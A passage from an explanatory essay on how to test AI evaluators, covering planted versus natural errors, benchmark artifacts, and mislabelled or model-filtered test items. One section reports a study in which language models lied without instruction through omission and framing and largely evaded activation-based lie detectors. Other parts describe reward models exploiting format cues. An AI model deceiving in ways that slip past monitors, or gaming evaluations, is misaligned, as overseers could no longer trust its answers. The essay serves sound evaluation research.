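GPT-5.1 had also produced 410 wrong answers of its own, and the system withheld only 43.7% of them. Even that figure overstates detection because of the confound. A natural error has no unaltered original to serve as a control, so the nearest substitute is the set of all correct answers, of which the system withheld 35.7%. The system was therefore only 8 percentage points more likely to withhold a wrong answer than a correct one. If it would have withheld 35.7% of the wrong answers regardless of their errors, the errors account for 8 of the remaining 64 points. That is a detection rate of about 12%, compared with 70% to 100% for the planted errors. This estimate is rough because the model probably gets harder questions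 wrong more often, and the system may withhold answers to those more often whether or not they are correct.

The labels are uncertain too. Another language model, GPT-5.4, labelled the answers right or wrong, and a later version of the labelling procedure changed 114 answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. But labelling errors can't explain much of the gap. Even if 30% of the answers labelled wrong were right, and the system withheld those at the same rate as other correct answers, it would have withheld only about 47% of the truly wrong ones. In two later runs, one of them on a different benchmark, the system withheld wrong answers about 6 points more often than correct ones.

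The likely explanation is that the planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks. They were failures the designers had foreseen, and GPT-5.1 rarely makes some of them, such as inventing a table. Venkat and Anjali are more worried about valid queries that answer a different question from the one asked. In their illustration, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2. The right answer is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The table exists and the query counts the matching rows correctly, so it passes the fixed rules. If all five attempts misread the question in the same way, their agreement counts in favor of the wrong answer.

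Lie detection has a similar gap between lies a model is told to tell and lies it tells without being told to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The test scenarios gave the model damaging information and a question from someone who ought to hear it. The researchers had added an instruction to deceive in most cases where the model lied. The smaller of two Llama models gave 271 of its 2,979 deceptive answers without such an instruction, and the larger gave 122 of its 2,928.

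A model may lie without instruction only in certain scenarios, so the researchers compared each lie with a truthful answer from the same scenario. They measured the probability that the detector scores the lie as more deceptive, which is 0.5 for guessing. For instructed lies, this probability was between 0.90 and 1.00. For uninstructed lies, it was 0.61 or 0.54 with the smaller model and 0.72 or 0.53 with the larger one, depending on the detector's training data. At the threshold the researchers used in practice, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

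Those uninstructed lies are subtle and tend to work by omission, euphemism or selective framing. Some hardly seem to be lies. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments are safe, and both the "deceptive" and the "truthful" answer say that shipments with hidden explosives got through undetected. The detector gave both a score of 0.09, which seems reasonable. So part of the gap may come from doubtful labels, and it is unclear how well an ideal detector would do. But a detector meant to catch deception in ordinary use will mostly face uninstructed lies, and its score of nearly 1.00 on instructed ones is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

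Evidence from peer review supports the same conclusion, but with more confounds. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 AI conference papers and had several AI systems review them. Their own system caught over 70% of the contradictions that concerned a paper's main claim, about four times as many as the next best system. They also tested the systems on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of a mistake. Their system raised a concern similar to the one in the withdrawal notice for 26% of these papers, and the other systems did so for 5% to 18%. When the concern had to match the notice exactly, the figures were 16% for their system and 2% to 9% for the others.

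Inserted contradictions may be easier to spot because they disrupt the text around them. When people checked 50 of them, they rated 34% as not fitting the neighboring sentences, though only 8% as obviously written by AI. However, the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine learning. Some withdrawal notices are also vague. One mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9, and a review that questioned the algorithm in Lemma 9 didn't count as an exact match. A reviewing system could also find a real mistake that the notice leaves out and get no credit. The comparison therefore supports the view that real mistakes are harder to find, but it doesn't show how much harder.

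### Planted errors as training data

Planted errors seem more useful for training an evaluator than for measuring how well it detects errors. Most of the training data for CriticGPT, an early example, came from a process that McAleese and colleagues called tampering, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing AI critic on the code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from these rankings.

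The researchers tampered with code because people find it hard to rank critiques when they don't know what is wrong with the code. They may overlook a serious bug that a critique also misses, or be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is valid. With an inserted bug, they can check whether the critique mentions it. The researchers also trained critics on rankings for unaltered code only. In automatic evaluations by GPT-4, these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspected that the rankings caused this, because contractors agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to refer to.

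The tests used held-out inserted bugs and bugs that human raters had noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on the natural ones. Part of that difference is probably because the human critics had an easier task with the natural bugs, all of which a person had already spotted. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, so planted errors aren't always easier than natural ones. Having contractors check each inserted bug against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler.

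The advantage carried over to natural bugs. CriticGPT found more of them, and made fewer false complaints, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. This is good evidence that planted errors can teach an evaluator something useful about real ones, at least in code, where a contractor with Python experience can write a believable bug. But the evidence dates from 2024 and concerns short programs and a model that is now far behind the best. McAleese and colleagues listed the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation, and suggested training models to insert errors more like the ones models actually make.

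Lie detectors may work better when trained on uninstructed lies than on instructed ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, much like the detector above, and tested each classifier on the kind of lie it wasn't trained on. It reports that classifiers trained on uninstructed lies separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with scores of 0.98 or more, where chance is 0.5. For classifiers trained on instructed lies and tested on uninstructed ones, the best scores were between 0.89 and 0.96. That gap is much smaller than the one Hollinsworth and colleagues found, perhaps because the uninstructed lies in the two studies differ in how obvious they are.

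### Errors that nobody knows how to plant

Some faults are hard to plant because nobody can say exactly what they consist of. For example, there is no rule for turning a promising research proposal into an unpromising one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore builds its benchmark from experts' preferences. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 prompts. The foil in each pair is the proposal that an expert liked less, not one that the researchers deliberately made worse.

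Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience supplied the labels. Four of them scored the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing disagreements with a partner. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher reported strong confidence in both final scores and the scores differed by at least two points. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, and 92 pairs remained.

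These labels took a lot of expert time. Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes in discussion for every five prompts. With 45 prompts and four researchers per prompt, that comes to 90 hours, or about an hour for each pair in the benchmark. Even this may have been too little. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers had roughly ten minutes per proposal and doubted that they could form a considered opinion in that time.

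The labels are also much less certain than those of planted errors. Before the discussions, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. But agreement was 68% among the judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and Baig and colleagues estimate 77% for the final benchmark. (On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.) To get this improvement, the benchmark leaves out close calls, which are probably most of the decisions that someone choosing between proposals has to make.

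The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and most others were near 50%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Models seem to have given too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, although they, like the human researchers, were told not to focus on this. When the prompt was left out, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Anyone planting errors would be unlikely to test for this bias, because nobody had a reason to expect it.

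Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though, as Baig and colleagues point out, they were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks. The models may be poor judges of research, or their preferences may differ from those of ten particular researchers without being worse. A test with planted errors would avoid this ambiguity, because an evaluator that prefers the answer with the error is wrong.

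### How far to trust planted errors

Planted errors are usually defended on the grounds that their location and label are known and that researchers can make as many as they like. The first two advantages are real. CriticGPT depended on them, and they let Teo and colleagues show that AI reviewers are more likely to miss a contradiction the further it is from a paper's main claim. That would be very hard to show with a few hundred withdrawn papers and their brief notices.

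Being able to plant many errors is a limited advantage. If Venkat and Anjali had planted 6,000 errors of each of the eight kinds instead of 60, they would have measured the detection rate for those kinds very precisely but learned nothing more about how the system handles its own mistakes. Natural errors are scarcer, and get scarcer as models improve. On the audit's second benchmark, GPT-5.1 gave only 73 wrong answers out of 983, fewer than the researchers' minimum of 100. But 100 natural errors are enough to estimate a detection rate to within about ten percentage points, and the gap in the audit was much larger than that.

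A planted error is more informative when the evaluator misses it than when the evaluator catches it. If an evaluator overlooks an invented citation that a script put into a short answer, it probably can't be relied on to catch invented citations in general. If it catches all of the script's citations, it may still miss ones invented in other ways. This doesn't hold for planted errors that someone has made especially hard to catch, like the bugs planted to test CriticGPT, since an evaluator may miss those and still catch most ordinary mistakes.

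It therefore seems best to collect some natural errors before deciding what to plant. Someone testing for invented citations could gather a hundred that models produced in ordinary use. Perhaps few are wholly fictitious, and most combine real authors with a title they never wrote, or cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't make. A script could then plant as many errors of those kinds as needed, for training and for finding out which ones the evaluator misses, as programmers do in mutation testing. The original hundred would be more useful as a separate test set, with its detection rate reported next to the one for planted errors.

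## Removing cues that reveal the wrong answer

A script that plants invented citations may make them look different from real ones. For example, it might write every citation as a surname and a year, while the real references in the good answers also include a title. An evaluator can then reject every foil by looking for missing titles, and score 100% without checking whether any of the sources exist. The missing title is an artifact, a property that is unrelated to the intended error but still separates the foils from the good answers.

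### How artifacts arise

Some of the clearest cases come from tests of models that match captions to images. Each item has an image, a true caption and a false one that differs by a few words, and the model should give the true caption the higher score. In older tests, a program made the false captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. This produced captions like "The grass is eating the horse", which anyone can reject without seeing the image. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two models that read only the captions, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks its grammar. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, these text-only models matched or beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used family of models that score how well a caption fits an image.

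Models trained on such foils can learn the artifact instead of the task. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on false captions that a program had made by adding "no" or "not". The model then got 99.5% of new items of this kind right, compared with 61.2% for a model fine-tuned without them. In SugarCrepe, their replacement for the older benchmarks, ChatGPT wrote the false captions and none relied on an added negation. The two models' scores on SugarCrepe differed by less than one point for every type of false caption, so the first model had probably learned little more than that a caption containing "not" is false.

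RewardBench's mathematics pairs have a similar flaw. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that every chosen answer gives its result in a box, while every rejected answer gives it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. After the swap, the format favors the wrong answer, so accuracy without the cue probably lies between those figures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this artifact as one reason why RewardBench no longer suits the best reward models. Another is that GPT-4 decided which answer was right in some of the harder chat pairs, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

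Anyone who read a few of the mathematics pairs could have spotted the boxes. But the code that prepares the data for the model can also introduce an artifact. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found one in the published code for LoRe, a method that adapts a reward model to individual users. The code stored each chosen answer as text but each rejected answer as a list containing the text, so the rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, the list was empty and the model received only a pair of brackets as the rejected answer.

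When the researchers discarded those turns and stored all answers as text, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than that of the reward model LoRe had started from. Testing on held-out pairs had not exposed the problem because the same code had prepared them. The score of 0.98 might have been a warning sign, since people's preferences are rarely so predictable.

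### Tests for artifacts

The most direct test is to hide the part of the input the task is supposed to depend on. For captions this is the image, and for many reward-model benchmarks it is the question. If a model still picks the good answer more often than chance, something in the answers reveals which one is good. Whether that is an artifact depends on the task. An arithmetic mistake is visible without the question, so a high score would be legitimate. For invented citations, it would make more sense to blank out the references in both answers, because the remaining text shouldn't help the model choose.

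Foils may also differ from good answers in style. One can check this with a simple classifier that uses features that reveal little about content, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". After training on some of the pairs, the classifier is tested on identifying the foils in the others. This can reveal a combination of small differences that comparing one feature at a time would miss.

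Short word sequences can also reveal the answer, especially in tests of grammar. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts from a collection of text. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) trained 5-gram models, which use only the previous four words, and tested them on 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages. The pairs test words like "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct and "She drinks milk anymore" is not. The 5-gram models chose the correct sentence in about two thirds of the pairs.

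Twelve multilingual language models averaged 94.5% accuracy on the pairs that the 5-gram models got right and 87.7% on the others. Whether the 5-gram models got a pair right predicted the language models' errors better than any other factor the researchers checked, including the distance between a word like "anymore" and its negation. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 points for the largest, so stronger models seem to depend less on familiar phrases. Güven and colleagues want n-gram baselines to become standard.

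If an n-gram model gets a pair right, a correct choice on that pair is weak evidence that a language model has learned the rule. The pair may still be sound, since knowing common phrases is part of knowing a language. An n-gram model also gets some pairs right by luck, which blurs the difference between the pairs it gets right and those it gets wrong.

Lengths and formats are quick to compare. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted the preferred answer in 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs. With so many pairs, this effect is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it is too small to matter. Formats are best checked by reading the exact text that the evaluator receives, which would have revealed the brackets in the LoRe data.

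In part of SugarCrepe, caption length often reveals which caption is false. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, gave the captions without the images to a Llama 2 language model and counted the more probable caption as its choice. The model was right 92% of the time when the false caption added an object to the true one, and 94% when it added an attribute. Each extra word lowers the probability of the whole caption, so the model usually rejected the longer, false caption. When the researchers used the average log-probability per token instead, accuracy fell to 52% for added attributes and 16% for added objects. The false captions with added objects could still be identified without the images, because a rule that always chose the caption the model rejected would be right 84% of the time.

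Finally, a language model can paraphrase both answers before the evaluator scores them again. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have helped the evaluator. Wu and colleagues paraphrased both the prompts and the answers in RewardBench, and the accuracy of a reward model they had trained fell by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. Accuracy can also fall because the paraphrase removes the error or adds a new one, or because the evaluator is unreliable on unfamiliar wording.

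### A worked case

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, applied several of these tests to their own benchmark. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote both answers to each question, following the list for the chosen answer and avoiding it for the rejected one. Ideally, an evaluator would work out what the user wants from a profile of their earlier questions.

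Ma and colleagues trained two style classifiers, one on the frequencies of 150 function words and the other on five measures: length, sentence length, number of sentences, variety of vocabulary and punctuation. Across three subject areas, the classifiers identified the rejected answers with 61% to 65% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The researchers conclude that style alone does not reliably separate the answers. That is fair, but the test sets contained roughly 150 to 215 pairs per area, enough to show that the classifiers did better than chance. If the classifiers labelled one answer at a time, comparing the two answers in each pair would probably raise their accuracy to between 66% and 71% (assuming normally distributed scores), which is about what many reward models score on the benchmark.

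Two further checks are more encouraging. The chosen and rejected answers share much of their vocabulary, with an overlap of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the chosen answers share 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the user's list as the rejected ones do, as one would expect if the answers differed mainly in content. When the researchers had another language model paraphrase every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. The models evidently don't depend on exact wording, although a paraphrase may preserve an answer's length and structure.

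The reward models in the benchmark's main results did not see the user's profile, so these results already test the models with part of the input hidden. Most models still scored between 60% and 75%, and the best score in any subject area was 75.9%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individual users want and what makes an answer good in general. Their human ratings fit this explanation, with chosen answers averaging 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness on a five-point scale and rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. An evaluator that simply prefers the more helpful answer should therefore beat chance.

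When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's list, it scored 98% to 99%, which suggests that the labels are mostly sound. But a score of 70% doesn't show that a reward model can judge what a particular user wants. To show that, the model would have to score higher with the profile than without it, and giving standard reward models the raw profile lowered their scores.

### Matching the source of both answers

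Avoiding artifacts is better than removing them, and the obvious way to do so is to produce good answers and foils by the same process. In SugarCrepe, people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. Udandarao and colleagues trained a captioning model and tested it on SugarCrepe with the images hidden. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.4% after further training on captions from the collection that had supplied SugarCrepe's true ones, so the true captions were partly identifiable by their source. The researchers recommend using either only real captions or only generated ones.

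The same applies to answers from language models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text by the language model they were built from, so they think a benchmark needs answers from many models to compare reward models fairly. If one model writes all the good answers and another writes all the foils, a reward model built from the first has an unearned advantage. (Training pairs whose two sides come from different models raise a similar problem.)

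If one model writes both the correct answer and the foil, the foils have only that model's style and the kinds of errors it tends to make. The two answers can also still differ in style, because they need different instructions. Gemini wrote every answer in Personalized RewardBench, but the style classifiers still beat chance, perhaps because avoiding the obvious points changes how a model writes.

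### Balancing and filtering

Another remedy is to keep only foils whose probability under a language model is close to that of the good answer. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, did this for a large caption benchmark. They made each false caption by replacing one object, attribute or relation in a true one, and discarded it if the two captions' log-probabilities differed by more than 5 nats, or 8 nats for relations. Nats are natural-log units, so a difference of 5 nats still allows one caption to be about 150 times as probable as the other.

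The filter was not enough, because GPT-2, a language model it hadn't used, still scored the true caption higher in up to 75% of the pairs in some groups. Limiting the size of the score differences leaves an artifact if most of them have the same sign.

Adversarial filtering removes items until a model that shouldn't be able to do the task scores no better than chance. For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues used their plausibility and grammar models. For each pair of captions, they subtracted the false caption's score from the true caption's score under each model. They then placed the pairs on a grid with one model's difference on each axis. Every cell has a mirror image in which both differences have the opposite sign. If 500 pairs fall in a cell where the true caption looks better and 120 fall in its mirror image, the method keeps all 120 and a random 120 of the 500. Afterwards, the sign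 of the difference no longer revealed which caption was true, and both models scored about 50%.

Gandhi and colleagues used a related method with three text-only models, repeatedly removing the questions that contributed most to the imbalance. This filtering kept 45% of the questions for captions with objects and attributes, but only 27% for captions that also had relations. The more complex captions therefore make up a smaller part of the final benchmark than of the original pool. Because the researchers reported each type separately, this does little harm, but it would distort a single overall score.

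In ordinary images, a caption saying that a horse is eating grass is far more likely to be true than one saying that grass is eating a horse, so it is sensible for an evaluator to favor the more plausible caption when an image is unclear. After balancing, the less plausible caption is true about half the time, so this habit loses as many points as it gains. Balancing therefore makes the score a better measure of whether the evaluator uses the image, but a worse measure of how often it would be right on ordinary captions.

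Filtering can also concentrate labelling errors. A caption meant to be false but actually true of the image will tend to look plausible, so its pair is more likely to be among the 120 that the method keeps in full. Suppose 12 of those 120 pairs are mislabelled, along with 10 of the other 500. Before filtering, 22 of 620 pairs are wrong, or 3.5%. Afterwards, about 14 of 240 are wrong, or 6%. Hsieh and colleagues had people remove such captions before filtering, which is safer.

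### Why artifacts survive the tests

SugarCrepe passed the tests that its builders had filtered it to pass. Udandarao and colleagues then tried other models.

| Model | Sees the image? | Accuracy on SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used in the filtering | No | 52.7% |
| Two other models from the same family | No | 67.8% and 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL, a general language model | No | 79.5% |
| Captioning model with the image hidden | No | 82.4% |
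| CLIP | Yes | 72.9% |

The filtering balanced only two scores, so true and false captions could still differ in other properties of their text. Each text-only test gives a lower bound on how much the text reveals. If one model scores 50%, another may still score 80%, and no list of baselines can include every possible rule.

An evaluator may not use an artifact even when the foils contain one. CLIP did worse with the image than the captioning model did without the image, so CLIP was not making full use of whatever cue distinguishes the true captions from the foils. But an evaluator trained on similar foils could learn the cue, as the model fine-tuned on negated captions apparently did.

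Gandhi and colleagues report that three text-only models score 48% to 50% on their balanced benchmark, but they used the same three models to balance it. Balancing with some models and testing with others would be more informative. One of the test models should be a classifier trained on part of the foils, since it can pick up cues that a general language model has not learned to associate with a wrong answer.

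One design cancels every cue in the text. It uses two images and two captions, each true of only one image, and gives credit only if the model chooses the right caption for both images. A model that can't see the images chooses the same caption each time, so it always gets one of them wrong. Winoground, a benchmark of 400 items, introduced this kind of scoring, and Udandarao and colleagues recommend it. The boiling-point questions about Mont Blanc and sea level work in the same way, because the right answer to each is a foil in the other.

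The images may still have artifacts, for example if one is a photograph and the other comes from an image generator. The design also requires every foil to be the right answer to some other question. A real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support can meet this condition, because two correct answers can swap references, but a wholly invented citation is wrong in every answer.

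## Checking that the wrong answers really are worse

A script that swaps references may pick a real paper that supports the claim as well as the original. The edited answer is then as good as the unedited one, but the test set still lists it as wrong. An evaluator can lose a point for a sound verdict on a mislabelled foil like this, and training on the foil can teach the evaluator the opposite of what the builder intended.

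### How labels go wrong

One cause is familiar from mutation testing, in which programmers make small changes to a program and check whether its tests then fail. Each changed version is called a "mutant". An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can tell the two apart. For example, changing "x < 10" to "x <= 9" makes no difference if x is always a whole number. No procedure can find every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs behave alike is an undecidable problem. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes trivial cases in which a language model had only added comments, which don't affect what a program does.

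Edits to ordinary text can fail in the same way. One RM-Bench item asks for the sorting algorithm Timsort in the programming language Lean 4. The supposedly correct answer merges the sorted pieces with "a merge sort-like approach" and the supposedly faulty one with "a divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so the edit introduced no error. Land and Bikel (2026) give this example and many others in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

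An edit meant to make an answer worse can even improve it. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, planted errors in diagrams that show the parts of a software system and how they relate. One of their edits removes a part, which improves the diagram if that part was unnecessary. They inspected 79 difficult cases by hand and found that 69 edits had made the diagram worse and 10 had done little harm. In a RewardBench item, the task is to write a program that averages a range of whole numbers and rounds the result to the nearest integer. For 1 and 2, the average is 1.5, which normally rounds to 2, but the program labeled correct gives 1 and the one labeled faulty gives 2.

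Making the good answer worse has the same effect as improving the foil. In one of RM-Bench's hard pairs, a user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The concise "correct" answer only restates the task in a sentence, while the detailed "faulty" answer contains a working program.

People sometimes disagree about which answer is worse. BLiMP labels "James is pleasant to flee from" as acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" as unacceptable, but half of the crowd workers who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

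### What wrong labels do to a score

If 6% of a test set's labels are reversed, a perfect evaluator scores 94%. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the test's author scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 94%. An equally accurate evaluator that makes unrelated mistakes scores about 89%, because it agrees with 94% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06). An evaluator can score above 94% only by repeating some of the author's mistakes.

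Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, using the answers of 114 models. For each item, they fitted a curve for the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the label:

P = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a(θ − b)).

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and c and d are the rates at which very weak and very strong models agree with the label. The researchers fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better, which happens when stronger models are more likely to reject the label.

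This method flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or 5%. GPT-5.4, which reviewed other models' arguments for and against each label, rated 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. The method can't distinguish a wrong label from a question on which strong models make the same mistake. It also flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions whose answers experts had checked.

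The method flagged 32% of RM-Bench's hard pairs in chat, 12% in code, 5% in safety and 3% in mathematics. These rates average 13%, so even if every flagged label were wrong, a perfect evaluator would still score about 87%. Wrong labels may therefore explain part, but not most, of reward models' low scores on these pairs.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B resembles the imaginary evaluator that shares the author's mistakes. It agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in the preference benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them. They haven't released the data, so Land and Bikel couldn't tell which.

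### Language models as checkers

The obvious way to find wrong labels cheaply is to use a language model. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro check 450 suspicious pairs from the test part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences. It flagged 191 labels as wrong. When the researchers added two models from other developers, at least two of the three models flagged only 118 labels, and all three flagged only 38. The models being tested rejected the human choice in 73% to 83% of the 191 pairs, compared with about 37% of all pairs. This may mean that the labels are wrong, or that language models share preferences that people don't have.

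Guofang Tang and Zheng Qu tested this kind of checking against human judgments in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. They used two sets of minimal pairs that include every individual judgment. About 20 crowd workers had judged each of 348 English pairs from BLiMP, and 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Tang and Qu counted a label as rejected if at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. By this measure, the judges rejected the labels of 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs.

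The checkers were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. One prompt told the model to act as a native speaker and choose the better sentence of each pair on first impression. Another told it to rate single sentences from 1 to 5, with the two sentences of a pair in separate requests. Under this second prompt, the model flagged a pair if it didn't rate the intended sentence higher. Tang and Qu preregistered their definitions, measures and decision rules before collecting any answers, and preregistered a second protocol before scoring any models on the pairs.

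To compare the models with people, the researchers repeatedly drew one, three or five of the human judges at random, then scored those judges and the models against the remaining judges.

| Checker | English: agreement with majority | English: rejected labels caught | French: agreement with majority | French: rejected labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 86% | 50% |
| Majority of three people | 92% | 46% | 91% | 50% |
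| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% | 93% | 49% |
| Models, forced choice | 94–95% | 9–20% | 90–91% | 38–46% |
| Models, separate ratings | 81–90% | 38–52% | 74–79% | 68–75% |

On BLiMP, the models' forced choices agreed with the human majority more often than five people did, but caught far fewer of the labels that people rejected than one person did. Both are possible because most labels are right, so a checker that approved every BLiMP label would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time without catching any rejected labels. Separate ratings caught more, but they also flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs whose labels were supported by at least three quarters of the judges.

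The preregistered test was whether the best model was clearly worse than three people at finding rejected labels in BLiMP. The model did worse, but with only 19 such labels, the difference could be due to chance.

### Why filtering raises the scores

In the second protocol, Tang and Qu scored the models that such benchmarks test, using ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and Gemini's ratings as the main filter. Among pairs whose labels most people supported, the models were on average 18.9 points less accurate on those the filter flagged than on the rest (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). Accuracy was lower on flagged pairs for every combination of tested model and checker.

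Removing every pair the filter flagged raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of random pairs. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, but people rejected the labels of only 85 of them, and it missed another 27 pairs whose labels people rejected. In one pair that it wrongly removed, 92% of the native speakers preferred the French word "copinages" to the English loanword "plugs", but eight of the ten tested models preferred "plugs". Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models have similar preferences because they learned from similar text.

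Part of the gap arises simply because pairs that anyone objects to tend to be hard. In a comparison added later, the gap was 13.7 points when one person flagged the pairs, 21.7 when the majority of three people did, and 19.5 with Gemini's ratings. So the main filter was more biased towards hard pairs than one person was, but not more than the majority of three. The gaps for forced choices were larger, from 27.5 to 32.2 points.

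A third preregistered protocol repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, with the same checkers, filter and tested models. The flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder, and removing them raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random did. However, the Dutch scores were about the same whether Gemini or people did the filtering.

The ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping places. The harm is therefore mostly to anyone who wants to know how good a model is, rather than which of two models is better.

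The study tested only small models, and the checkers had to answer without explaining their reasoning. A label that most people reject may also be right in some dialect. More importantly, native speakers are the authority on what sounds natural, but not on whether a proof is valid, so models may be better at checking errors of logic. *FaithformBench* (2026) offers some support for this. Three models judged that 97.8% of 12,784 edits to mathematical solutions had made a step invalid. People who checked 219 of the edits agreed with one of the models, GPT-5.2, 95.9% of the time, and the model was stricter in seven of the nine disagreements. But if 2.2% of edits fail to make a step invalid, we would expect only about five such edits among the 219, which is too few to show how many the model misses.

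### Judges who know the criterion and judges who don't

Even if the good answer is better, the intended error may not be the reason. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this with two judges. The researchers start from a criterion such as "cite primary sources", generate questions to which it might apply, and collect 20 answers to each. One judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, from 1 to 10. The other scores overall quality without seeing the criterion.

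The researchers first check that the criterion matters for the question. They split the answers into those that meet the criterion (scored above 7 by the first judge) and those that don't (scored below 7), then compare the two groups' average scores from the second judge. They keep the question if the difference is between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A smaller difference suggests that the criterion is irrelevant, and a larger one suggests that the comparison is too easy.

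They then check each pair. Let A be the gap between the two answers' scores from the judge who knows the criterion, and B the gap from the judge who doesn't. Both gaps must be positive, so a pair is out if the answer that violates the criterion seems better overall. The attribution ratio

A / max(A, B)

must be at least 0.6. In one pair, the question is which drug for high blood fats carries no risk of muscle damage. The right answer, omega-3 fatty acids, scored 9 for the criterion and 8 overall, while a fluent answer recommending fenofibrate scored 1 and 6. The gaps are 8 and 2, and the ratio is 1. With gaps of 2 and 5 the ratio would be 0.4, and the researchers would discard the pair because something else probably explains most of the preference.

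Using both judges to choose training pairs seems to help. A model trained on legal pairs chosen using both scored 47.9 on a test of legal practice, compared with 44.1 when only the judge that had the criterion chose the pairs and 42.5 when only the other judge did. The model scored 41.3 before training, and training on random pairs lowered its score to 33.4, perhaps because many of those pairs rewarded the worse answer. Each score after training comes from a single run.

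A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the criterion explains the preference, since the answers may also differ in length or style. Both judges are the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different prompts, so they may miss the same errors. For a test set, the requirement that B be positive is a bigger problem. If the second judge misses an invented citation, it may give both answers the same score, which removes the pair. A test needs such pairs most, so it would be better to have people review them than to delete them.

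### A procedure for human checking

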